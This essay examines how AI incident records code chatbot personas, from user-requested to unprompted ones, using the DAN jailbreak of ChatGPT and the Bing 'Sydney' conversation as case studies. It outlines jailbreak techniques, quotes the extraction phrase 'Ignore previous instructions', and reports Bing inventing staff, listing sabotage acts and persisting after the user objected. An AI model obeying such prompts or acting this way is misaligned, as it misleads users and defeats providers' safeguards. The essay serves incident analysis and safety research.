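# Provoked and unprompted chatbot personas in AI incident records

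## What incident records say about causes, and where provocation fits

An AI incident record is a short, structured account of an event in which an AI system contributed to some harm. Two records can both contain the description "chatbot threatened user" even though one user had asked the chatbot to play a villain and the other had asked for help with homework. The person filling in the record has to decide whether, and how much, that difference changes the cause they enter.

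Researchers and a few public bodies keep AI incident records to make repeats less likely, much as aviation authorities do with theirs. Incident coding means filling in a record's fixed fields, such as cause, actor, intent and harm. Attribution is the part of the cause that a coder assigns to the AI system. Elicitation is anything a user does, before or during a conversation, that makes a given behaviour more likely, intentionally or not. Provocation, in the everyday sense, is a stronger form of elicitation.

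### Why a chatbot has a persona

A chatbot's persona is the character it speaks as, with a steady name, tone and set of attitudes. No one scripts that character line by line. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes the voices of patient teachers, polite clerks, film villains, jealous lovers and people losing their temper in forums. A model that predicts such text well can continue any of these voices.

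In a second round of training, the developer trains the model on example conversations and rewards the replies that raters prefer, until the model usually replies as a helpful assistant would. This makes the other voices unlikely but does not remove them, so a request can bring one back.

The company that runs the product then adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that come before the conversation and that the user normally cannot see. These may give the assistant a name, a manner and a list of topics to avoid. The conversation itself comes last. The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own earlier replies, so once a tone such as sulkiness appears, it tends to persist in later replies.

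Even so, the same messages can give different replies on different runs. The program usually draws the next token at random, with odds that follow the model's scores. If z_i is the score of token i, the standard rule is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator picks. Near zero the top-scoring token almost always wins, and at higher values the unlikely tokens get more of a chance. One early draw can send the rest of a reply down another path. Companies also update models and system prompts, and some products carry over notes from earlier conversations, so two people who type identical words may not be giving the model identical text.

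For a coder, then, a failure to reproduce a reply proves little. Suppose a conversation ends in a threat once in a hundred runs. Someone who reruns it fifty times has a 61% chance of never seeing the threat (0.99 to the power of 50), but if a million people have that conversation, about ten thousand of them will get a threat. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about made-up facts, noting that with millions of monthly users, even a small probability of error affects thousands of people.

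### Four degrees of elicitation

The odds of a hostile reply depend partly on what the user typed, so anyone coding incidents needs a way to grade provocation. The coding schemes in use don't include a graded scale for this. A working scale with four degrees is enough to compare cases, and its examples are invented.

- Requested: the user tells the system to act as the character. A user types "play a kidnapper and threaten me", and the chatbot does.
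- Steered: the user presses towards a mood or theme without specifying the behaviour that follows. A user spends an hour asking a chatbot what it secretly resents, and it threatens him.
- Triggered: an ordinary message or search result sets off the behaviour, and the user did not seek it. A user asks for a summary of a web page that happens to insult the chatbot, and the chatbot threatens her.
- Unprompted: nothing in the known conversation asks for, presses towards or plausibly sets off the behaviour. A pupil asks for help with fractions, and the chatbot threatens him.

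The word "known" matters in the last of these because an unpublished earlier message could move the case up the scale. The line between "steered" and "triggered" is also unclear, since it depends on what the user intended.

The scale also doesn't show whether the user did anything wrong. Misuse means using a product outside the purpose or terms set by its provider, even if that use was foreseeable. A novelist who asks a chatbot to play a villain may be using it as the company intended.

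### Which events get a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that its editors build from press reports, court filings and other open sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which "an AI system is implicated". It defines an issue as an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected.

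To decide whether a system is implicated, editors apply a but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Atherton and McGregor apply the test only to the system, asking whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system need not be the sole or main cause. It is implicated in both the villain case and the homework case, because neither user would have received a threat without the chatbot. An editor could also apply the test to the user's request, which would count as a cause in the villain case because the chatbot would not have made the threat without it. The guide does not tell editors to do this, and a yes-or-no test could not divide the cause between the system and the request, which would require a numerical method.

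Provocation has more effect at the harm requirement. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a chatbot's reply is not an incident merely because it is false or offensive, and that they should look for evidence such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm. A user who asked a chatbot to play a kidnapper has usually not been harmed when it does. The requested case therefore tends to be left out or classed as an issue, while the pupil's case stays in if the threat shook him. Provocation thus affects which cases the database contains, even though no one enters it as a cause. A researcher who counts hostile chatbots in the AIID will probably find fewer requested ones than users have produced, and no field records the reason.

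*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse, whether intentional or not, and harm to health includes psychological harm. A company therefore cannot exclude an event from this definition by showing that the user broke its terms.

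The two definitions differ on near misses, which the AIID classes as incidents and the OECD as hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incidents and hazards among the field's unsolved problems and notes that statutes mostly use narrower categories of serious harm.

After accepting an event, the editor has to decide whether it is a new incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant" because text and image generators produce the same kind of failure thousands of times, too often for editors to index by hand. A variant is a separate event with the same system, similar harms and the same causative factors (the current guide's wording is "substantially similar" factors). Neither text settles whether a user's request is a causative factor. If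 it isn't, the kidnapper and fractions cases become variants of a single incident, and a count of incidents won't distinguish them. Atherton and McGregor advise a looser "related incident" link where the mechanism differs substantially, which seems the right treatment for a requested threat and an unprompted one from the same chatbot.

### Fields for the cause

The AI Incident Database labels incidents with three causal fields from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks extracted from a variety of sources. The database's *MIT* page defines entity as the main cause (AI, human or other), intent as whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and timing as whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Timing doesn't help distinguish provoked from unprompted personas, because a chatbot in public use is post-deployment whatever the user typed.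 Of the 988 labelled incidents, 958 are post-deployment.

One would expect provocation to be recorded in the Entity field, which is for the main cause of an incident. Its definition gives "generating harmful content" as an example of an AI cause and "improper use of AI systems" as an example of a human cause. A villain persona that the user requested may fit both, so the coder has to choose.

Intent is a different problem, because its definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. The villain-seeker wanted the threat, but the developer presumably did not. In the published totals, 416 incidents are labelled "intentional", but only 281 have a human as the entity and 8 have "other", so at least 127 must combine an AI cause with an intentional outcome. That combination makes sense if a person supplied the goal and the system carried it out, and it would be a fair way to code a requested persona.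 The pupil's case would then be coded as AI and unintentional. This would separate the two ends of the scale, but steered, triggered and unprompted cases would all get the same code. Single entries deserve some caution, because Simon Mylius generated the labels automatically and the page describes its account of the taxonomy as provisional.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which has a narrower purpose. An annotator labels what the system was for (such as translation), how it was built (such as with a transformer neural network) and which technical fault led to the harm (such as distributional bias). The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential", links it to the supporting passage in a news report, and adds a comment where the reasoning needs one. In the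 first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were only "potential", a reasonable share for labels based on press reports.

A user's provocation is not a technical fault, so it doesn't fit naturally among the failure causes. An annotator could still record it in a comment or propose a new label, since the set is open. Paeth and colleagues concede that GMF fits poorly where people misuse a system that works as designed. In the villain case, a chatbot that plays a kidnapper in a story has arguably worked, but it has failed if it carries on after the user says stop.

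The "known" and "potential" marks are the most useful part to borrow. A coder who has seen only half a transcript could enter "steered, potential", and someone with the other half could later change it to "known". The GMF procedure also poses a risk for persona cases, because annotators look up earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal and use those labels as a guide. The kidnapper and the fractions may both come from a general-purpose chatbot, so the label on the earlier incident may influence the label on the later one.

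The OECD has the most flexible field of all. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Criterion 3, which is mandatory, covers how the AI system relates to the incident, and the reporter may tick several answers. Three are for a system that directly caused the harm, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. The others are "overreliance and intentional misuse", human error, a breach of legal requirements, and "other". Each has room for an explanation. A reporter can therefore record both the chatbot as a direct cause and the user's misuse, which the MIT entity field does not allow. But because overreliance and intentional misuse share one item, only the free text would distinguish a user who trusted a chatbot too much from one who spent an evening breaking its rules. None of the listed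 answers suits a user who pressed hard but misused nothing.

### Fields for the circumstances

A coder who cannot enter provocation as a cause may still be able to record that it happened. The harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closest to a dedicated place. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, four questions concern whether the event was a test or demonstration: by developers, producers or researchers in controlled conditions, by the same people in operational conditions, and by users in each of the two. The definitions count journalists with the developers. A reporter who probes a chatbot that is open to the public would therefore get a "yes" for operational conditions, in the same field as an engineer from the company. (The definition for user tests in controlled conditions contradicts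 itself as written, since it requires both "yes" and "no" for the same event.)

A separate question identifies records about a "report, test, or study of data" rather than about the AI itself, where nobody describes an actual injury, damage or loss. It is little use for records about personas. It excludes research papers on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a chatbot's rules) because they study the AI itself, and it also excludes users' accounts of their own bad experiences with a chatbot.

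All of these fields record the purpose of the conversation rather than its content. A tester may type something innocent, while a lonely user who isn't testing anything may press the chatbot for hours. CSET's field for "abnormal or atypical operational conditions" would suit that user better, but according to the page, annotators mostly leave it blank. CSET's question about intent to harm is whether someone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm, so it doesn't obviously cover a user's prompts.

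Two optional criteria in the OECD framework serve a similar purpose. Criterion 13 is a tick box with a short answer for recording use in an "unintended/wrongful way". Criterion 28 is an open text field for the steps that reproduce the incident. It may be the best field for recording provocation in any of these schemes, because a reporter can paste in the messages and state how many of the total runs gave the same result. Readers can then judge the degree of elicitation without relying on the reporter's description.

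The AIID's own record has no such field. Its deployer field may hold users and attackers as well as companies, but the definition covers anyone who "intentionally used the system", which includes the pupil with his fractions. Atherton and McGregor also offer editors three lenses for looking at an event: misuse (someone uses AI in order to cause harm), failure (the system does something harmful against reasonable expectations) and security (an attacker exploits a weakness). The pupil's case is a failure. A jailbreak may count as a security matter, and the steered case fits none of the three well.

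That leaves only the prose parts of a record to describe provocation. The guide's pattern for titles includes the system, the harmful act and the target, but not what the user did first, so two very different events can have the same title. In the description, a paragraph of about 500 characters, an editor can include a clause such as "after the user asked it to play a kidnapper", and can explain the reasoning in an optional editor's note. Neither the clause nor the note is required.

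The steered example is the hardest of the four to code. Suppose the man who spent an hour asking about secret resentments later lost sleep over the threat, and a coder has his full transcript.

| Field | Likely entry | What a later reader learns about the hour of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| AIID description | One clause in a short paragraph | Whatever the editor found room for |
| AIID deployer | The company, perhaps also "chatbot users" | Nothing |
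| MIT entity | AI, or human if the coder finds the questions improper | Nothing certain |
| MIT intent | Unintentional | Nothing |
| GMF failure cause | A technical label, marked "potential" | Something, if the annotator adds a comment |
| CSET test questions | "No", unless he was trying the chatbot out | Nothing, or that he was testing |
| OECD criterion 3 | Direct cause or contributing factor | Nothing without the free text |
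| OECD criterion 13 | Blank, unless he broke the provider's terms | Nothing |
| OECD criterion 28 | His messages, in order | Nearly everything |

Two coders could reasonably fill in this table differently. Sidhu and colleagues accept such disagreement as normal and report that no single taxonomy covers the whole AIID. Assuming a full transcript is also optimistic. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may lack the text a user supplied, that logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and that the but-for question is about an event that never took place, so it may be unanswerable. These problems affect provocation more than most causes, because the evidence for it is in the user's half of the conversation, and the user often decides how much of that to publish.

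### Attribution, liability and blame

An entry for cause does not establish legal liability or blame, though readers can easily mistake it for a verdict. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect. They also warn that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability. Blame is a moral judgement of someone's conduct, whereas a court or regulator decides liability under a particular law, and that decision may depend on what a company owed its users and what it could have foreseen.

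Attribution concerns only how much the system contributed to the event. The guide treats interfaces, data and workflows as part of the system, along with the model, so a hostile persona that came from the company's own system prompt counts as part of the system's contribution.

Causation, legal liability and blame can differ within a single incident. The threat to the pupil is almost entirely attributable to the system, yet he may have no claim that a court would hear. In the case of the requested kidnapper, the user caused much of what happened, but if that user was nine years old, a regulator might still hold the company liable for allowing the game. The man who asked about resentments did much to prompt the threat, but he deserves no blame for his curiosity. A coder who lowers the system's share of the cause because a user behaved badly, or raises it because the company is rich and careless,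 is recording a judgement about people in a field meant for causes.

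## DAN: users instruct ChatGPT to play a character without rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about two weeks, Reddit users were sharing a message that told it to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character supposedly exempt from OpenAI's rules. If ChatGPT took up the role, the user could ask it questions that it normally refused. On the four-degree scale this is a requested persona, because the user wrote or copied the character and knew it was fiction.

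### From the first DAN to the models of 2026

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) and Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) credit the character to a 22-year-old student who posted as walkerspider and gave only his first name, Walker. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry on the internet-fad site Know Your Meme, instead names another Reddit user, who posted a guide on 15 December. Walker told Getahun that he spent about an hour and a half testing his wording. Other users were already making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but he said he meant his to be neutral.

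Within days, according to The Washington Post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN. They suspected that OpenAI was blocking the workaround, but the company declined to comment. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the revisions. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December and DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023. DAN 5.0 followed on 4 February. It added a pretend threat to end the character's existence if it broke role, which helped the prompt spread well beyond Reddit. Vice reported two more versions on 7 February.

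The threat seemed to work, though a language model can comply with a threat without feeling fear. The Washington Post explained that a show of fear followed by compliance is a plausible reply to a death threat.

OpenAI did train against jailbreaks in general. Willison (2023), a software blogger, quotes an *MIT Technology Review* report that the company's researchers used one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. More than three years later, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), a July entry in the organisation's automated incident monitor, describes users still bypassing the refusal rules of ChatGPT and other chatbots. Its machine-written summary doesn't mention personas or give a success rate, so the entry is weak evidence on whether a DAN-style character still works.

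### What users wanted and what came out

The makers of DAN mostly gave reasons that had little to do with hurting anyone. Walker wanted to show that the restrictions weren't very strict. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, told Getahun that breaking the rules had a "fun side" and that OpenAI had made the model too restrictive. The maker of DAN 5.0 wanted to see whether the filters would fail, and whether the post would be more popular than those of other DAN makers. The maker of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT and to help programmers by revealing its failures. They were explaining their own rule-breaking to reporters, so their accounts are probably somewhat flattering.

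The Washington Post reported that ChatGPT, playing DAN, blamed the CIA for the murder of John F. Kennedy, predicted to the minute when AI would escape human control, and explained in what order to remove someone's teeth to cause the most pain. Vice reported that it also listed words common in racist and homophobic arguments, claimed that a strong dictator should replace democracy, and endorsed violence against people because of their race, gender or sexual orientation.

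Most of this evidence is what users chose to post, and people rarely post refusals. CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* noted that the prompt didn't always work. When reporters for Vice tried it, ChatGPT took on the role but declined to say the worst word DAN knew. The press reports therefore show what ChatGPT could produce as DAN, but not how often it did.

### A requested output and a failed safeguard

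A better incident description would be that ChatGPT, at a user's request, played a character without rules and endorsed racial violence. "The chatbot turned hostile" is less accurate because "turned" suggests a change the user didn't expect, when the user had specified it in advance, and "hostile" suggests a target, which the user usually wasn't.

A request for a character doesn't specify everything the character will say. The maker of DAN 5.0 asked for a statement that would break OpenAI's guidelines and got one. Walker says he asked only for a character that ignored the preset restrictions, and one reply called Hitler "a product of his time". A coder should therefore record both the message that set up the character and the question just before the reply.

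A coder judges whether an output was requested by comparing the reply with what the user asked for. To judge separately whether a safeguard failed, the coder compares the reply with what the provider said the system would refuse. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed the ability to "reject inappropriate requests" among ChatGPT's features, but warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". An exception for occasional failures hardly covers a prompt that strangers could copy from a forum and reuse. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, complained that ChatGPT could recite its standards but could not enforce them against a clever user.

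A user can request an output without a safeguard failing. In the test by Vice, the reporters requested the persona and the safeguard held. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes a student who used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway, which ChatGPT will write anyway, so there was no safeguard to bypass. It also describes a professor who used a jailbreak to get a basketball prediction that ChatGPT had refused to make. This bypassed a restriction, but the restriction protected nobody in particular. The endorsement of racial violence was both a requested output and a serious failure. Both the request and the safeguard's weakness pass the but-for test, since a stronger safeguard would have produced another refusal.

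### Harm depends on what happens next

A chatbot can produce a requested output that its safeguards should have blocked without harming anyone. The AI Incident Database's current guide would exclude such an event, for example when a user reads DAN's opinion of Hitler and then closes the window. In *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, an editor's review of the database's first ChatGPT entries, Lam (2023) acknowledged that nobody knew whether anyone had carried out the dangerous instructions that users extracted. Lam did identify harm to OpenAI's reputation.

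The OECD's monitor treated a similar character differently. OECD's *ChatGPT 'Diablo Mode' Bypasses AI Safety Filters, Produces Harmful Content* (2023) classes it as an incident because the harm has already happened once the system gives dangerous instructions. Software wrote that reasoning, and the page carries a warning that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The reasoning also fits poorly with the OECD's own definition, under which instructions that nobody follows are at most a hazard.

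A list of slurs can hurt people who come across it on a forum, but only if someone posts it there. If a coder finds that a reader was hurt, the poster is a cause as well as the system, even if the poster only wanted attention.

Users can also turn the text against someone who never opened the chatbot. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) reports that a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to a cyberstalking campaign in which he used chatbots to impersonate a university professor and invite strangers to her home for sex. The platforms he used let customers design a character and direct how it responds to other people. Based on the report, the chatbots may have worked as the platforms intended, but the professor was still a victim. This differs from DAN, where a safeguard clearly failed but there was no clear victim.

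Some platforms let one user publish a character for others to talk to, so many cases fall between a private joke and a crime. OECD's *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025) covers user-made imitations of celebrities that had sexually explicit conversations with teenagers and gave them advice on drugs and self-harm. The maker requested the persona, but a teenager who thought she was chatting with a pop star's double did not request what followed, so for her the case may be triggered or even unprompted. A coder who enters "requested" should say who made the request.

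### What the AI Incident Database entered

The DAN story is one of 11 reports under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 420*, which covers users who bypassed ChatGPT's filters by various methods. Three other entries in the database involve a character or an output that a user asked for. *Incident 975* covers at least 10,000 chatbots that people allegedly created to promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. *Incident 899* covers Character.ai users who built imitations of school shooters and their victims. In *Incident 631*, the support chatbot of the delivery firm DPD swore and criticised the company. Software assigned the codes in all four entries.

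| Entry | What users did | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 420 | Got round ChatGPT's filters, in some cases with personas such as DAN | AI | Unintentional |
| Incident 631 | Asked DPD's chatbot for a poem about how bad the company was | AI | Unintentional |
| Incident 899 | Built characters modelled on school shooters and victims | Human | Intentional |
| Incident 975 | Built characters that promote self-harm and other dangers | Human | Intentional |

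The split may exist because the makers in the last two entries built lasting characters that other people could use, while the users in the first two were having their own conversations. The wording of the records may also explain it. The description of the DPD case attributes the event to a malfunction after a system update and omits the customer's part, although Fortune (2024) reports that the chatbot wrote its critical poem at his request. A program that classified the event from such a description would have had no information about the request. Four entries are too few to decide between these explanations.

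Incident 420 covers both DAN and reports of racial bias in ChatGPT's answers. Its codes, "AI" and "unintentional", are reasonable for the bias reports, so they don't settle how to code DAN. For DAN alone, "unintentional" would be hard to defend, because the user had a goal and achieved it. An AI cause with an intentional outcome suits a requested persona best, but that combination appears in none of the four. A separate record for DAN could use it, with "requested" and "safeguard failed" in the description. Under the current guide, that record would probably be an issue until someone identified a person who was harmed.

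"Human" and "intentional" are fair codes for Incident 975, since people set out to make those characters. But the entry lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as alleged developers, and five chatbot platforms and "unidentified online communities" as alleged deployers. A single "human" label doesn't record how much each of them contributed. The entry also describes some of the chatbots as jailbroken and others as custom-built. Both kinds get the same codes, although the jailbroken ones had a safeguard that failed and the custom-built ones may never have had any.

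The evidence for the entry is also thin. It consists of one news report, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), about research by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. The figure of 10,000 is a count of chatbots. The entry lists whole groups as harmed, such as teenagers who use chatbots, but doesn't describe an injury to any one person.

### Is a requested persona ever a system incident?

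OpenAI treats DAN as a weakness in the model, although someone could argue that a chatbot playing the part it was given is working correctly. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, excludes "DAN and related prompts" by name, along with "getting the model to say bad things to you". OpenAI explains that such problems are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly and that they often need substantial research. It asks people to report them through a different form.

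In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a second bounty scheme that also excludes jailbreaks. The scheme may consider other flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix, which is a more helpful test. Incident records could apply the harm part of that test to requested personas. That would leave out most of what users did with DAN but keep the case of a teenager harmed by someone else's character, who didn't request it and so can't have consented to it.

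A person who types a threat on a word processor writes every word, whereas a chatbot character composes new replies to strangers even while its maker is asleep. The provider may also have said that the chatbot would refuse to write such things. The word processor is therefore a poor comparison for a defender of the "never" view, who could use it to argue that the maker is still the cause and the chatbot only a tool.

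The other reply is that providers knew about the practice within weeks. This is roughly right for OpenAI, though the early evidence is circumstantial. Users noticed in December 2022 that DAN was failing, but only suspected that OpenAI had intervened. By 12 February 2023, about two months after the first DAN, Getahun had published an article on it and asked OpenAI for comment. In April a spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them, although it might ban users who kept violating its policies. Sean McGregor, who later co-wrote the AI Incident Database's guide, told Getahun that users' queries were helping OpenAI build its guardrails.

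What OpenAI knew matters less to the cause field than this reply assumes. DAN's answers had the same causes whether or not anyone at OpenAI had read about it on Reddit. What a company should have foreseen is mainly a question of liability, and the law has its own rules on foreseeable misuse. But the history does rule out the excuse that one ingenious user found a freak weakness. By February 2023 the weakness had persisted through several rewordings of the prompt, and anyone could try it by copying and pasting. A record that named only the user as the cause would omit the weakness in ChatGPT that was the same from one user to the next.

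## The New York Times conversation with Bing's chatbot, message by message

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, typed questions to Bing's chatbot for about two hours. He didn't give it a finished character to play, as DAN users did with ChatGPT. By the end it had listed acts of sabotage that might satisfy its darker side, declared that it loved him, and told him that he didn't love his wife. Microsoft had announced the chatbot, a new part of its search engine that ran on OpenAI technology, a week earlier and had so far let in only a limited group of testers.

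Roose described the evening in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), and the newspaper published the transcript. Six weeks later, McGregor (2023) reprinted the transcript in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, with a commentary that compares the chatbot to an improvising actor. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, so his reading is especially relevant to coders. His copy is nearly complete, but it briefly summarizes three replies that disappeared from the screen and omits a last line that Roose quotes in his column.

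### The conversation in stages

Roose sent 61 messages. The table groups them by what he was asking for and codes each group on the four-degree scale.

| Messages | What Roose wrote | What Bing replied | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Asked for its code name and rules | Refused, but asked how he knew when he guessed "Sydney" | No persona to code yet |
| 6–14 | Asked about its feelings, wishes and stress | Mostly cheerful, with complaints about users who test it | Steered, lightly |
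| 15–20 | Asked about its "shadow self", unfiltered | Wished to be free, to break its rules and to be human | Steered, close to requested |
| 21–28 | Asked for destructive acts and fantasies | Listed some, asked him to stop, called him pushy | Steered, close to requested |
| 29–41 | Apologised, then asked about its makers and its powers | Invented staff, complained about them, claimed it could hack any system | Steered |
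| 42–49 | Said he trusted it, accepted its offer of a secret, asked why it loved him | Declared its love and kept explaining it | Steered |
| 50–59 | Asked five times to leave the subject | Returned to love after four of the requests, then helped with a rake | Triggered, persisted after objection |
| 60–61 | Thanked it and remarked that it seemed to want to talk | Returned to love | Triggered |

Roose could guess the code name because it had leaked along with the rules. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reports that users extracted both from the chatbot with commands such as "Ignore previous instructions", and that Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the leaks were genuine. The rules were Bing's system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt.

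McGregor reprints 38 instructions, most of them routine. The chatbot is to identify itself as "Bing Search", search the web when a user wants information, be positive and engaging, and never disclose the alias "Sydney". If a user asks for something harmful, even under a pretext such as acting or testing, it is to add a disclaimer or do something similar but harmless. None of the instructions gives it a grievance or a romantic interest. McGregor warns that a chatbot's account of its own instructions may be inaccurate, but several of Bing's replies to Roose repeat phrases from this list. When he asked to see the rules, it called them "confidential and permanent", the same words used in the last instruction.

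In messages 6 to 14, Roose moved from the rules to feelings. He asked whether Bing would like to change any rule (it said no), what new ability it would choose (seeing images) and what stressed it out (people who test, trick or insult it). The question about stress was already steering the chatbot, though gently.

In message 15, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the hidden part of a person that holds their darkest traits, and asked what Bing's was like. Bing summarised the idea from search results and said it doubted it had a shadow self, but then suggested it might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. In message 16, Roose repeated those two wishes and asked Bing to "be as unfiltered as possible". Bing replied with the speech he quotes in his column, about being tired of the Bing team's control and wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

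In message 16, Roose came close to requesting a persona by asking Bing to describe the shadow self from the inside. Bing opened its reply by calling the exercise an experiment and not its real self, possibly because of the instruction about disclaimers. But "steered" is still the better code for the character, because Roose asked open questions and built on the answers instead of specifying its attitudes in advance, as the makers of DAN had done.

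The list of destructive acts is harder to classify. In message 21, Roose asked for "a destructive act", and Bing's answer disappeared from the screen, leaving a stock apology. He asked again in message 24, stressing that the question was hypothetical and broke no rules. Users kept DAN working the same way, by rewording refused questions until the chatbot answered. This time Bing's list stayed up. It included deleting the company's files, spreading malware and manipulating users into illegal acts. Because Roose had asked for destructive acts, a strict coder could enter "requested" for that one reply.

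In this stage, Bing asked him to leave it alone or change the subject in its replies to messages 23, 26, 27 and 28. After the first request he reworded his question, and after the second he asked Bing, "as a friend", to keep going. Bing then called him pushy and manipulative. When he asked whether it would stay in the conversation a little longer, it told him to go away, and he apologised.

These protests are not evidence that the chatbot felt discomfort, just as DAN's obedience to a death threat was not evidence that it felt fear. They help a coder classify the incident, because after four of them Roose could hardly have thought he was having an ordinary chat with a search engine.

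### From friendship to love

Roose didn't ask Bing to declare its love, which he writes came "out of nowhere", but the transcript shows a longer lead-up than his column suggests. After apologising, he asked whether they could be friends, then asked about the people who built Bing. It invented three, Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee. When he pointed out that the companies' websites didn't list them, Bing replied that these were not their real names. Roose said this was unfair to Bing and asked how it felt, and Bing replied that its makers were using it and lying to it.

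Several messages later, Bing ended a reply by asking Roose whether he believed, trusted and liked it. Roose answered in message 42 that he trusted and liked it. Bing then offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he chose the secret, "something you've never told anyone". After some build-up, Roose said yes again. In its reply to message 44, Bing said that it was really called Sydney and was in love with him.

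The whole exchange had moved towards closeness with Roose's encouragement, so "steered" is a fair description, but a declaration of love was only one of several things that might have followed. Bing was the first to offer to tell a secret. The part of the secret about its name probably came from Microsoft's instructions, which forbid the chatbot to disclose the alias "Sydney". That makes the alias an obvious answer when a user asks for something the chatbot has never told anyone.

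From message 50 onwards Roose made five explicit requests to talk about something else.

| Message | Roose's request | Where the reply ended up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Announced a change of subject and asked about Bing's new responsibilities | It hated them and loved only him |
| 52 | Asked to change the topic because he was getting uncomfortable | It wanted to talk about love |
| 56 | Suggested films | It liked films that made it love him |
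| 58 | Suggested programming languages as a less personal topic | It named three and wanted to learn the language of love |
| 59 | Asked it to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake | It gave advice on rakes |

All five replies began by agreeing to change the subject. Only the one about the rake did so, and the change lasted for two messages. When Roose thanked Bing, it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He typed "no, but i get the feeling you do", and it replied that it just wanted to love him and be loved. Roose's remark gave Bing some prompting, so this return to the theme is weaker evidence of persistence than its responses to the four failed requests.

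The total depends on the counting rule. Message 57, about Bing's favourite science-fiction film, only followed up his suggestion of films, but Bing's reply returned to love. In five other messages he objected without proposing a new subject. He called Bing's declaration of love weird, suspected manipulation, mentioned his marriage, said it was happy, and promised that he was not in love with Bing.

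Roose also kept the conversation on love at times. He asked why Bing loved him and whether it declared its love to many people. Right after first asking for a new subject, he told Bing that it seemed lovestruck without knowing his name. His claim that Bing returned to love however hard he tried to change the subject is therefore accurate from message 52 onwards, but it overstates his efforts before that.

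### Why one code isn't enough

If a coder labeled the whole conversation "steered", readers would reasonably assume that Roose got roughly what he pressed for. That is true of the dark fantasies, but in the last part he asked about films and the chatbot declared its love for him. Labeling the whole conversation "triggered" would also mislead readers, because it would hide how hard he worked to get the list of destructive acts.

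The but-for test doesn't separate the two stages, because Roose's messages were a cause of both. Bing would almost certainly not have produced the list without his questions, and it would probably not have declared its love or persisted with it without the friendly messages he sent before it told him its secret. The stages differ in his most recent messages, in which he pressed for more during the first stage and asked Bing to stop during the second.

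Of the four degrees, "triggered" best fits the chatbot's persistence. The user asked an ordinary question about films and wasn't seeking a love speech. "Unprompted" would go too far, since the earlier conversation plausibly set the theme. But the scale grades only how a behaviour was elicited and can't record that the user later objected. A coder should therefore add a note such as "persisted after objection" and give the message numbers. The case of the invented kidnapper who carries on after the user says stop would need the same note.

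Roose's earlier prompting partly explains the love stage, but the two stages involve different faults. Three of Bing's replies about destruction and hacking disappeared from the screen, apparently because a filter caught them, while all fifteen of its consecutive replies about love stayed up. A better filter for violent content might have removed the list, but it would not have helped a user who wanted to talk about films. A record meant to prevent repeats needs to include both faults.

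### McGregor's improviser

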